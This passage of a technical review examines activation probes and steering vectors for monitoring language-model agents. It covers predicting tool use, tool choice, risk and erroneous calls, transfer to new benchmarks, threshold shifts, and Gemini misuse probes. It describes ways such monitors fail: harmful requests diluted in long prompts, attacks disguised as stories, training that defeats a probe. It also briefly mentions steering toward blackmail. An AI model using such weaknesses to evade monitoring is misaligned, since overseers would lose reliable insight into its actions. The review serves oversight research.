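A random split of the data can put closely related examples in both the training and test sets, which can inflate the probe's score. In *what happens when a collusion probe only finds a thin signal*, the probe had an AUROC of about 0.60 to 0.66 under ordinary cross-validation. This fell to between 0.55 and 0.60 when the researchers held out one whole scenario at a time, so up to half of the apparent signal was specific to familiar scenarios.

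Sun and colleagues ran a milder version of this test on their need probes. In each of their three task categories, they trained on three of the five environments and tested on all five. The trade-off between accuracy and tool calls was close to that of the original probe. But three-fifths of the test tasks came from environments used in training, which can hide a failure on the other two. If a probe's accuracy were 88% in the training environments and 73% in the new ones, its average would still be 82%. Separate scores for the new environments would be more informative. In a harder test, they applied the Qwen3-4B probe without retraining to six outside question-answering benchmarks. Its AUROC ranged from about 0.67 to 0.80, compared with 0.948 on When2Tool, so the probe transferred only partly.

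Tatsat and Shater's main test uses sessions held back from training, though they don't explain how they made the split. These sessions can still involve the same tools and much the same requests as the training sessions. Their BFCL test, which includes the trading session, is much harder because it also changes the benchmark.

Steering experiments need their own control. If adding an emotion vector makes blackmail more likely, the emotion may be the cause, or the model may react to any strong disturbance. Researchers often add a random vector for comparison, but this is a weak control because a random direction in thousands of dimensions mostly misses the directions the model uses, so it may have little effect even at the same length. A learned direction for an unrelated concept, such as Fomin and colleagues' direction for cats, is a stronger control because the model uses it. Esakkiraja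 and colleagues used a control of this kind, a true-or-false vector, and it changed no tool-call decisions.

The studies of need and risk have run only some of these tests:

| Study | Text-only classifier | Matched prompts, different actions | New scenarios | Unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | None reported | None reported | Partly within When2Tool, plus six outside benchmarks | Did not steer with a vector |
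| Cheng and colleagues | None reported | None reported | New questions of the same kinds | None reported |
| Tatsat and Shater | None reported | None reported | New sessions and BFCL | Random features, removed only from the probe |
| *Structured but Silent* | Three | Matched requests, but no actions | Yes, including five new domains | Did not steer |

Without the missing tests, we don't know how much of each score comes from the situation, and these probes may still read more than that. Training a text-only classifier would be an easy way to start finding out.

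### Evidence from interventions

The best evidence that a probe reads the coming action comes from experiments that change the hidden state. Adding the tool-call vector switched every decision on the verb pairs, and steering along Cheng and colleagues' call direction corrected most wrong decisions. A direction that only correlated with certain topics probably wouldn't have these effects. A call probe that reads along a direction that changes decisions, just before the model answers or calls a tool, therefore probably reads the coming action.

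Steering along a direction can change an agent's actions even when reading that direction predicts them poorly. Steering may push the internal state much further along the direction than it ever moves by itself. If most of the natural variation along the direction comes from the topic, a probe will mainly detect the topic. In Fomin and colleagues' tests, steering effects didn't translate into a robust monitor.

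The intervention results also apply only to the choice between calling a tool and answering. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Tatsat and Shater intervened on a need or risk direction, so it remains unknown whether those directions influence what the model does.

Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, steer a model using a probe's predictions, without altering any hidden state. At each reasoning step, the model writes several candidate sentences, and their method keeps the one for which the probe most strongly predicts the desired behavior. They report that this lowers output quality less than steering with a difference between average activations.

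This approach also keeps the situation fixed, because all the candidates follow the same text. If choosing candidates by the probe's score changes the later behavior, the score must track more than the original prompt. It could still depend on obvious wording in the candidates, such as "I should look this up", which a text-only classifier would also detect.

### A cheap reader of situations

An operator may not need to know the exact action in advance. In the trading session, the risk probe correctly indicated that the agent was working where mistakes could be costly. The operator could then check every call in that session after the model writes it. A list of tool names would be enough to let "get_account_info" through and hold "place_order" for approval.

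Using a probe to choose which calls to check can save a lot of work even if most of its alerts are wrong about the next call. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, 50 of them high-risk. A probe flags sessions that contain 1,000 of the calls, including 45 of the high-risk ones. Only 4.5% of the flagged calls are high-risk, but the operator can cover 90% of the high-risk calls by running a slow, careful check on a tenth of the total.

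The probe needs little extra compute because the agent has already computed the hidden states, but a classifier that counts words also needs very little. The probe is worth installing if it finds more of the 50 high-risk calls than that classifier does when each flags sessions totaling 1,000 calls.

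## Can internal states show which tool will be called and whether the call is wrong?

A call probe predicts whether an agent will use a tool, but not which one. If the agent can search and send email, the operator needs to know which it is about to do. Researchers have tried to read the choice of tool just before the model writes the tool's name, and to detect errors at that point or after the call is complete.

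### One average state per tool

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, read the choice of tool without training a classifier. For each tool, they take two or three example requests and average the hidden states at the last token of the prompt:

v = (1/n) Σ hⱼ

This average is the tool vector. For a new request, they compute the cosine similarity between its hidden state and each tool vector, then pick the tool with the highest score.

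In a toy model with two-entry states, the search tool might have the vector (1, 2) and the email tool (2, 1). A request with the state (1, 1.8) has a cosine of almost 1.00 with search and 0.83 with email, so the reading is "search". To steer the model towards email, Wu and colleagues add a multiple of the difference between the two vectors:

new h = h + α(v_email − v_search)

With α = 0.7, the state becomes (1.7, 1.1). Its cosine is now 0.99 with email and 0.86 with search.

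They take the reading after the model has started the call, immediately before the tool's name, so it comes only a few tokens before anyone could read the name in the text.

### The tool or just the topic?

Wu and colleagues compared the tool indicated by the tool vectors with the tool each model wrote on BFCL, which offered about four tools per request. Base models are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

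| Model | Writes the right tool | Tool vectors give the right tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 3% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 5% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 10% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 92% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 95% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 90% | 53% |

The hidden states of the base models in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* may contain little more than what the request is about. BGE-small, a separate text encoder given only the request, identified the right tool 81% of the time. The latest version of the paper added this comparison, which weakens an earlier abstract's claim that the base models' results suggest they encode the right tool before they can write it.

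The gap between reading and writing isn't common to all base models either. Qwen3-4B's base version wrote the right tool 58% of the time, and 80% when the prompt supplied the start of the call. Supplying the start of the call didn't improve the Gemma base models' results.

A harder test uses tools that all share one topic. τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, has an airline environment with 14 tools. Wu and colleagues trained linear probes on real multi-turn conversations to predict which tool a model was about to call. They kept only the tools that a model had called at least ten times, so each probe chose among five to nine tools.

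| Model | Tools | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 8 | 61% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9 | 66% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5 | 89% |

Some tools are called more often than others, so always guessing the most common one would do quite well. Wu and colleagues estimate that this guess would be right at most 27% to 57% of the time, depending on the model, and that the probe's accuracy is at least 32 percentage points higher on every model. They also replaced the tool names with labels from "act_A" to "act_N", then reassigned the labels so that every tool had a new one. Probes trained on one assignment worked equally well on the other, so they don't depend on particular names.

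The probe therefore detects more than the general topic. But a user who asks to cancel a flight has revealed a lot about the next call, and Wu and colleagues didn't test how well a classifier could predict the calls in these conversations from the text alone.

Another experiment shows that the hidden state also depends on which tools are available. Wu and colleagues kept the request the same but deleted the tool it needed. In 35 cases across three models, the model then named a different tool from the list. The researchers could identify that replacement from the last-layer state after the deletion in 22 of these cases, but from the state before the deletion in only 7.

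### Switching the choice

The main steering experiment uses a list of 15 tools, which gives 210 ordered pairs of an original tool and a target. The researchers added the difference between the two tool vectors once, at the last layer and the last token of the prompt. Each of the eight instruction-tuned models, which have 4 to 27 billion parameters, then wrote the target's full name for 56% to 78% of the pairs, compared with at most 1% without steering.

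The earlier abstract reported 93% to 100% for models of this size. Scoring probably explains much of the difference, because the original software counted a switch even if only the start of the tool's name was right. Four of the 15 tools have names that start with "get", including "get_weather" and "get_news". A change at the last layer affects only the first token the model writes, and the model completes the name from the unchanged prompt. If the user asks about the weather, steering towards "get_news" produces "get", which the model then completes as "get_weather".

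This limits how many pairs can switch:

- Each of the 11 tools with a unique first token can be the target from 14 other tools, which gives 154 pairs.
- Each of those 11 tools can also switch to at most one "get" tool, which adds 11 pairs.

The maximum is therefore 165 of 210, or 79%, and the strongest models almost reach it. When Wu and colleagues renamed the tools so that every name started differently, the number of switches rose from 119 to 187 for Gemma 3 4B and from 150 to 188 for Qwen3-4B.

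Steering worked less well on real tools. The test used three tools from each of five domains in ToolBench, a collection of real programming interfaces. Across the eight models, steering moved the call to the right domain in at least 87% of pairs but to the right tool in only 23% to 37%. Switching from "send_email" to "send_message" failed in all 12 attempts on three models.

When steering successfully switches the tool, the model often writes suitable arguments for the new one. Gemma 3 4B, steered from a stock-price tool to a search tool, searched for "Apple stock price". But when it was steered from an alarm tool to a directions tool, it answered a request to set an alarm for 7am by asking for a route to the nearest hospital.

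Steering might change the model's choice, or it might only make one name more likely to come out. To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues compared the tool-vector difference with an output direction, which directly raises the score of the target name's first token. The numbers are switches out of 210:

| Model | Middle layer, tool vectors | Middle layer, output direction | Last layer, tool vectors | Last layer, output direction |
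|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92 | 2 | 119 | 136 |
| Qwen3-4B | 125 | 45 | 150 | 165 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53 | 6 | 125 | 159 |

At the last layer, steering works almost entirely by raising the tool name's score. When Wu and colleagues removed the part of the steering vector along the tools' output directions, at most 2 pairs still switched. In the middle layers, 92% to 100% of the switches remained after the same removal, so the tool vectors capture part of the choice before the model turns it into a word. Wu and colleagues picked the middle layers for their large differences, but the tool vectors kept their lead there on other held-out requests.

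All these steering tests use a single request and a fixed list of tools. For longer tasks, Wu and colleagues instead replaced the model's call with the tool identified by the reading whenever the two disagreed. On 20 airline tasks, the change in success rate across five models ranged from −30 percentage points (six fewer tasks solved) to +5 (one more). None of the changes was statistically significant. There was little reason to expect an improvement, since the instruction-tuned models on BFCL named the right tool more often than the tool vectors identified it.

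### What kind of capability a request needs

Tool vectors require example requests for every tool on the list. *Structured but Silent* instead uses three probes to detect what a request needs, whichever tools are available: outside information (source), calculation or other processing (transformation), and changes to some system (world effect).

A request to find this month's utility bills and pay the largest needs all three of these, while a question about which element has the symbol Fe needs none.

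On the 920 ordinary test requests, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B were 97.3% accurate for the source, 97.3% for transformation and 99.2% for world effect. A constant guess would be 50% accurate for each. All three probes were right on 94% of requests, about as expected if their errors were independent. They did worst on requests that needed all three capabilities, where all three were right 87.8% of the time.

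The world-effect probe is the closest to a risk probe. Its labels depend on the verbs in the request rather than the names of tools, so words such as "book" or "delete" may explain much of its 99.2% score.

A label for the whole request, like a label for a high-stakes conversation, doesn't show which step is consequential. For example, an agent asked to pay the largest bill will probably begin with a harmless search.

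### A close second choice as a warning

Before the model writes a tool's name, a small gap between its state's cosines with the two tool vectors can also be a sign of a wrong choice. In the toy model, the request for a search had cosines of 1.00 and 0.83, a gap of 0.17. A request with the state (1.4, 1.6) has cosines of 0.97 and 0.93, a gap of 0.04, so its state is almost as close to one tool as to the other.

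Wu and colleagues tested on BFCL whether wrong choices are more common when the gap is small. They compared the gap with two measures from the model's output probabilities. The first-token margin compares the first tokens of the two most likely tool names, and the full-name margin compares the whole names.

| Model | Wrong calls | AUROC, gap | AUROC, first-token margin | AUROC, full-name margin |
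|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 of 495 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13 of 496 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61 of 455 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 469 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

The gap is about as good as the full-name margin, though there are few errors to judge this by. It adds less than a tenth of a millisecond, while scoring every full name takes more than twice as long as processing the prompt.

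The earlier abstract reported 14 to 21 times more wrong calls among the requests with the smallest gaps than among those with the largest, on Gemma 3 12B and 27B. The latest version covers four models, but not Gemma 3 27B, and reports errors 2.9 to 15 times more concentrated in the quarter of calls with the smallest gaps. Both ranges are based on few errors, so either could change a lot on new data.

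For an operator, how many wrong calls the warning stops and how many correct calls it holds back matter more than these ratios. Holding back the 30% of Gemma 3 4B's calls with the smallest gaps would stop 15 of the 20 wrong ones, but about nine in ten of the held calls would be correct. For Qwen3-4B, the same rule would stop 43% of the wrong calls, not much more than the 30% expected from holding back the same number of calls at random.

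The gap also gives no information about the tool call's arguments. If the agent correctly chooses the email tool but is about to enter the wrong address, the operator needs a later check to catch the error.

### Checking the finished call

Healy and colleagues describe their detector as real-time because it needs no extra run of the model. But it reads the call's closing bracket, so it can stop the software from running the call but is too late to stop the model from deciding to make it.

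They tested it on 2,411 calls per model from Glaive, a dataset of conversations with tools for tasks such as calculating loan payments and calorie needs. They counted a call as wrong if its tool or arguments differed from the recorded call. For comparison, they ran each request three times and checked whether the calls agreed.

| Model | Detector's accuracy | Accuracy of comparing repeated calls | Always answering "correct" (approximate) |
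|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86% | 95% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 93.5% | 76% |
| Qwen-7B | 74% | 94% | 89% |

The last column follows from the results for repeated calls. On GPT-OSS, that method raised no false alarms, missed 21% of the wrong calls and misclassified 5% of all calls, so wrong calls must make up about 24% of the total (0.05/0.21). If the detector faced the same mix of calls, it beat always guessing the same answer only on GPT-OSS.

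The detector's reported recall equals its accuracy for all three models, which suggests that the recall is an average over correct and wrong calls. The recall therefore doesn't show how many wrong calls the detector catches. The detector's main advantage is that it runs the model only once.

Comparing repeated calls doesn't always work so well. *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?*, a follow-up by Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues, tested two signals, agreement among five samples and the model's token probabilities. On seven models, these methods had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.62. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, 2026) instead analyses the pattern of attention between tokens and reports an AUROC of 0.900 on Mistral 7B, its best result among the models tested.

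Yeats and colleagues ran the largest comparison across models, testing 18 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on 750 BFCL questions. They dropped four that made too many errors and trained linear probes on every fifth layer of the other 14. The probes read the last token of the finished call, so they too can only stop the call from being executed.

Most of these probes had an AUROC above 0.80 at most layers. They did best in the middle to late layers, which suggests Healy and colleagues' choice of the last layer wasn't ideal. Probes on models with 70 billion parameters scored about 0.06 higher than probes on models with about 8 billion.

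False alarms are still common. At a cut-off that catches 90% of the wrong calls, the later-layer probes also flag about 34% of the correct calls for the largest models and 50% to 60% for the smaller ones. Llama-3.3-70B gets 10.5% of its calls wrong, so at a false-alarm rate of 34%, only about a quarter of the flagged calls would actually be wrong.

Much of the AUROC may also come from differences between programming languages. Llama-3.3-70B made 54 of its 79 errors on the 150 questions about Java and JavaScript tools, and the other 25 on the 600 questions about Python tools. A score based only on the language, with Java highest and Python lowest, would have an AUROC of about 0.78 for both this model and Qwen3-8B. Yeats and colleagues don't report AUROC within a single language, so it is unclear how much their probes detect beyond the language.

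The same doubt applies to Yeats and colleagues' test on new types of error. They trained probes on wrong values, missing arguments and syntax errors, tested them on unnecessary calls, invented names and arguments of the wrong type, and then did the reverse. Many of the probes had an AUROC above 0.75 in both directions, which they take as evidence of a general sense of correctness. But if each type of error occurs mostly in Java and JavaScript, a probe that detected only the language would transfer just as well. They didn't test the probes on a second dataset or on tools left out of training.

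Ordinary software can already catch many of these errors by comparing the call with the tool's description. For Llama-3.3-70B, it can catch 38 of the 79 errors, including calls with invalid syntax or the wrong type of argument. The other 41 are unnecessary calls and plausible but wrong values, which this check would miss. A separate AUROC for those 41 would better show whether the probe is worth adding.

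## Do the readings hold on other tasks and other models?

Yeats and colleagues trained and tested their error probes on questions from one benchmark. An operator would use a probe on requests that its makers never saw and, after an update, on a different model. Three claims about such a move are easy to confuse:

| Claim | Tests in the two main studies of need probes |
|---|---|
| The same probe works on new tasks | Tatsat and Shater moved probes from Nemotron to BFCL, and Sun and colleagues moved one from When2Tool to six question-answering datasets |
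| The same recipe works on a new model | Sun and colleagues trained a probe for each of six models, Tatsat and Shater for each of two |
| The same probe works on a new model | None |

The evidence is strongest for reusing the recipe, which means collecting new labels and training a new probe. Sun and colleagues' need probes had an AUROC of at least 0.89 on all six models, and Gong and colleagues' procedure for finding a tool-call vector also worked on six further models, though unevenly. Tatsat and Shater mean this kind of reuse when they write that their recipe "transfers across backbones", and they still changed the layers, the SAEs and, for the need probe, the number of features and the penalty on weights.

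### From Nemotron to BFCL

Tatsat and Shater cut BFCL's multi-turn sessions into steps, as they had done with Nemotron, and took the need labels from the benchmark's answer key. They ran the probes they had trained on Nemotron without retraining them or adjusting any cut-off. The need probe agreed with the answer key on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma.

Both figures are higher than on Nemotron, where the probes were right 75.3% and 71.4% of the time. It would be odd for a probe to work better on unfamiliar data, and a likelier explanation is that the mix of steps changed. Tatsat and Shater don't give the share of BFCL steps that needed a tool, but it follows from three other figures they publish for each model. Let n be that share, m the share of needed calls that the model missed, u the share of no-tool steps at which it made a call anyway, and A its overall agreement with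 the answer key. Every disagreement is either a missed call or an unnecessary one, so

1 − A = n·m + (1 − n)·u

and therefore

n = (u − (1 − A)) / (u − m)

For GPT-OSS, A is 83.6%, m is 10.8% and u is 56.3%:

n = (0.563 − 0.164) / (0.563 − 0.108) = 0.399 / 0.455 ≈ 0.877

For Gemma, the figures are 87.6%, 0.2% and 98.5%:

n = (0.985 − 0.124) / (0.985 − 0.002) = 0.861 / 0.983 ≈ 0.876

This is arithmetic on rounded figures, not a published result, and it assumes that all the rates cover the same steps. That assumption is probably sound, because the share is almost the same for both models, as it should be if they were run on the same sessions.

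| Agreement with the answer key | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE need probe | 87.7% | 77.7% |
| Raw need probe | 84.7% | 81.9% |
| The model's own actions | 83.6% | 87.6% |
| Always answering "needed" (calculated) | 87.7% | 87.6% |

None of the four probes beats the constant baseline, and Gemma's SAE probe scores ten points below it. A high rate of agreement with the answer key means little here, because Gemma's actions matched the key 87.6% of the time even though the model called a tool at nearly every step, whether or not the step required one.

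The GPT-OSS probe may still have detected something. Out of 1,000 steps, about 877 needed a tool and 123 didn't. A probe that missed 40 of the 877 but correctly identified 40 of the 123 would provide useful information, yet it would have the same score as one that always answered "needed". Distinguishing the two requires a confusion matrix or an AUROC, and Tatsat and Shater publish neither for BFCL.

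The published figures show that the GPT-OSS probe behaved differently on BFCL than on Nemotron. On Nemotron, it found 74% of the steps that needed a tool and raised false alarms on 23% of the others. At those rates, it would have agreed with the BFCL answer key only about 74% of the time. It actually agreed 87.7% of the time, so it must have found at least 86% of the steps that needed a tool. The need for a tool may be more obvious in BFCL, or the new format may have raised all the scores. The need scores from the trading session discussed earlier, which range from 0.767 to 0.997, fit either explanation because all five steps called for a tool.

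Tatsat and Shater conclude that the need probe transfers best as a warning of missed calls. Such a warning can't help much with Gemma, which missed only about two needed calls in 1,000 steps. Gemma's probe disagreed with the answer key at 223 steps in 1,000. At most 124 of these can be false alarms, so the probe failed to flag at least 99 steps that needed a tool. GPT-OSS missed about 95 needed calls in 1,000 steps, so a warning could catch more, but Tatsat and Shater don't report how many of these missed calls the probe flagged.

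The comparison between raw and SAE probes is just as hard to interpret. The SAE probe scores three points higher than the raw probe on GPT-OSS and four points lower on Gemma. When 88% of steps need a tool, a probe can increase its agreement by predicting "needed" more often, so neither difference shows which kind of input transfers better.

The risk probes did much worse than on Nemotron. Their agreement with the assigned tiers fell from between 88% and 96% to between 44% and 53%:

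| Risk agreement on BFCL | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE probe | 46.6% | 43.7% |
| Raw probe | 52.2% | 52.9% |

Always guessing the most common of the three tiers would be right at least a third of the time. It could be right much more often, but the mix of tiers is unpublished. Some of the drop may come from the labels, because Tatsat and Shater built their scheme around Nemotron's tool names and then had to fit BFCL's tools into it.

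The prompt format changed as well. In an example from Tatsat and Shater, the Nemotron version of a household budget question is a conversation that includes the reasoning and each calculation with its result. The BFCL version is only the question, paired with a list of expected calls in a different notation. Their probes average the last 32 tokens of the prompt, so a change in how prompts end could alter much of the average even if the user wants the same thing.

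### From When2Tool to ordinary questions

Sun and colleagues' transfer test is more informative because they report AUROC and also train a fresh probe on each new dataset. They used Qwen3-4B with a search tool on six sets of factual questions, some of which require several facts in sequence. They trained each fresh probe on half of a dataset, usually 250 questions, then tested it and the transferred probe on the other half.

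| Dataset | AUROC, probe from When2Tool | AUROC, probe trained on this dataset |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.731 | 0.746 |
| TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA | 0.742 | 0.798 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| Bamboogle | 0.675 | 0.802 |
| MuSiQue | 0.695 | 0.640 |

The transferred probe averages 0.74 and the fresh probes 0.77, compared with 0.948 on When2Tool's own test tasks. Most of the drop remains even when the probe is trained on these questions, so poor transfer isn't the main cause. This fits the earlier finding that the need for a tool is harder to read for facts than for arithmetic. The small training sets explain only part of the drop, since a probe trained on just 225 When2Tool tasks still reached 0.926 on that benchmark. They also make the comparison between transferred and fresh probes rough. On MuSiQue the transferred probe beat the fresh one, and the large gap on Bamboogle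 is based on 63 test questions.

Sun and colleagues also tried Probe&Prefill on these datasets and cut the number of searches by up to 56%. They used the fresh probes for this, so the savings aren't evidence that the When2Tool probe transfers. A plain instruction that made tool use mandatory also reduced the searches, oddly enough:

| Searches and accuracy | Default | "Tool use is mandatory" | Probe&Prefill, best setting |
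|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 802, 26.0% | 367, 26.0% | 404, 28.8% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 670, 36.4% | 312, 36.0% | 297, 39.2% |

Probe&Prefill got seven or eight more questions right out of 250 than the instruction did, at the best of five thresholds.

Sun and colleagues' milder test within When2Tool combines results from new and familiar environments, so it doesn't show how well a probe does on the new ones alone.

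### A good ranking with a bad threshold

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but an operator needs one, and it can fail on new data even if the ranking is perfect. Suppose three steps that need a tool have totals (before conversion to probabilities) of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.4, and three that don't have −0.3, −1.0 and −2.0. A cut-off at zero gets all six right. Now suppose a new prompt format adds the same vector δ to every hidden state:

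w·(h + δ) + b = (w·h + b) + w·δ

If w·δ is 1.5, the totals become 3.5, 2.5 and 1.9 for the steps that need a tool and 1.2, 0.5 and −0.5 for the steps that don't. The AUROC is still 1, but the old cut-off now wrongly flags two of the three steps that don't need a tool. Moving the cut-off to 1.5 would fix both errors.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured such a shift on probes for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They set the threshold of a linear probe on Llama-2 to give false alarms on 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. It gave false alarms on 19.8% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users. They used only 200 prompts to set the threshold, but chance variation in a sample of that size is about 1.5 percentage points, far too little to explain the difference. Resetting thresholds on real users'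 prompts brought the false alarm rate closer to the target, but some detectors then missed most attacks of a particular type despite a high AUROC.

The same thing happened with recorded agent sessions in Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2025), *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*. Instead of a linear probe, they used a detector that measures how far a hidden state lies from those of conversations that follow a company's rules. They calibrated it on short synthetic dialogues and tested it on 50 airline-service sessions from τ-bench, half of which broke the rules. The AUROC was 0.87, but the F1 score at the original threshold was 0.67, the same as flagging every session would give (precision 0.5, recall 1). After they reset the threshold using about 14 labelled sessions, F1 rose to 0.86.

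Readings can shift down as well as up when the material changes. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set a probe's threshold so that 10% of readings exceeded it on one collection of text. On other material, the share above the threshold ranged from 3.8% for answers full of numbers to 12.7% for chat instructions. For the malicious-prompt classifiers in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. An operator therefore can't correct for a shift by always raising the threshold.

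A change in the mix of cases calls for a new threshold even if the hidden states for each kind of step stay the same. If the share of steps that need a tool goes from π to π′, a well-calibrated probe's total should change to

new total = old total + ln(π′/(1 − π′)) − ln(π/(1 − π))

Going from Nemotron, where 51.5% of steps need a tool, to BFCL, where 87.7% do, adds about 1.9 to the log-odds that a step needs one. A step with a need probability of 0.30 on Nemotron has log-odds of −0.85. With BFCL's mix, the log-odds would be 1.05 and the probability about 0.74, which would move the step from "not needed" to "needed". This correction requires an estimate of the new share but no retraining.

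Statistical methods for setting thresholds offer less protection than their guarantees suggest, because the guarantees hold only when new cases resemble the calibration data. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests several of these methods on a probe that predicts when a robot will fail. One standard method met its false-alarm target in 57% to 71% of runs on familiar tasks, but in at most 21% on new ones. Another method met its targets far more often and gave no threshold when the data couldn't support one, which at least warns the operator.

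Changing a probe's threshold doesn't help if the probe no longer reliably scores the cases it should flag above the others. The probes Schwarz tested had an AUROC of at least 0.996 when the harmful and harmless requests were broadly different, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on matched pairs, where resetting the threshold still left many errors. Fomin and colleagues' probes also failed to carry over between most domains. An operator moving a probe to a new system should therefore first check its AUROC on a labelled sample from that system, and reset the threshold only if the AUROC is still high.

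The size of that sample depends on the false-alarm rate the operator can accept. Fourteen sessions were enough for Rachmil and colleagues to find a rough midpoint between two equally common groups. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, a sample of 200 harmless steps would leave two above the threshold, so one unusual step could change the threshold substantially.

### Long prompts and a probe in use on Gemini

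An agent's prompt grows with every tool result, so its length can change greatly within one session. Google DeepMind ran into this problem while developing probes for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that check users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in products. These probes detect misuse by users, not decisions about tools, but the difficulties are relevant to both.

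The simplest of them averages a linear score over all n tokens of the prompt:

total = (1/n) Σ w·h_t

The probe, which averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt, missed 13.7% of short attack prompts but 99.1% of long ones, in which the researchers had placed a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code. The ordinary code lowers the average. For example, if a 200-token request scores +4 per token and the surrounding code scores −1 per token, the average is 4 for the request alone, 1.5 with 200 tokens of code, and −0.99 with 100,000.

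Taking the highest score in the prompt avoids dilution but creates the opposite problem, because a longer prompt has more chances to contain a misleading token. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off an alarm, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

or 0.5% for a prompt of 5,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000, roughly the average length of the long harmless prompts in the test. One probe that relied on maximum scores caught every long attack, but it also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts, compared with 1.1% of the short ones.

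The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest. Although they trained it on short prompts alone, it missed only 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts also worked, but its training was 22 times as expensive. Handling long prompts didn't make the selected probe robust to other changes. It still missed 42% of the attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

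They chose each probe's threshold by weighting errors differently. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a legitimate security question. To avoid inflating the results, they tuned the thresholds on different kinds of prompts from those in the final test. The system could also pass a prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash when the probe was uncertain. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, though the uncertainty in this result was large.

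The need probes for agents read at most the last 32 tokens of the prompt, so extra text can't dilute the signal in the same way. It can still change the hidden states at those tokens. The two main studies don't report how their probes' scores vary with prompt length, and most When2Tool tasks are short.

### A new version of the model

Each of a probe's weights applies to a particular entry in one model's hidden states. Sun and colleagues' need probe has 59,392 inputs for Qwen3-1.7B and 663,552 for Llama-3.3-70B, so neither version can run on the other model. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B both use vectors of 5,120 numbers, so a single-layer probe trained on one could run on the other. But there is no reason to expect the 300th entry to mean the same thing in both models, so the probe's output would probably be meaningless.

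A probe is more likely to keep working after an update to the same model, which is also the more common case, because fine-tuning often changes hidden states only a little. If fine-tuning shifts them all by a similar amount, the operator may need only a new threshold. If it changes the direction that separates the two kinds of step, the probe needs retraining. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Tatsat and Shater tested a probe on a later version of its model. Training can also change a model in ways that defeat a probe, so a probe that scored well before an update may not score well after it.

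SAE probes also depend on the SAE's features, which Tatsat and Shater acknowledge may change with the model version and the way the SAE is trained. One of their top need features for GPT-OSS is number 90,074 in layer 23, labelled "numbers and numerical data". A newly trained SAE might have an unrelated feature at that number and split the old one into several. The operator would then have to retrain the probe and check its labels again even if the language model hadn't changed, whereas a raw probe wouldn't need retraining in that case.

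Developers can keep the same probe through every update to the agent if they run the agent's transcript through a second, fixed model and apply the probe to that model's hidden states. Rachmil and colleagues do this when they have no access to the agent's internals. It takes just under a second per conversation, compared with 0.05 seconds or less when the detector can use hidden states the agent has already computed. But the second model receives only the text, so its hidden states can't reveal anything about the agent that isn't in the transcript.
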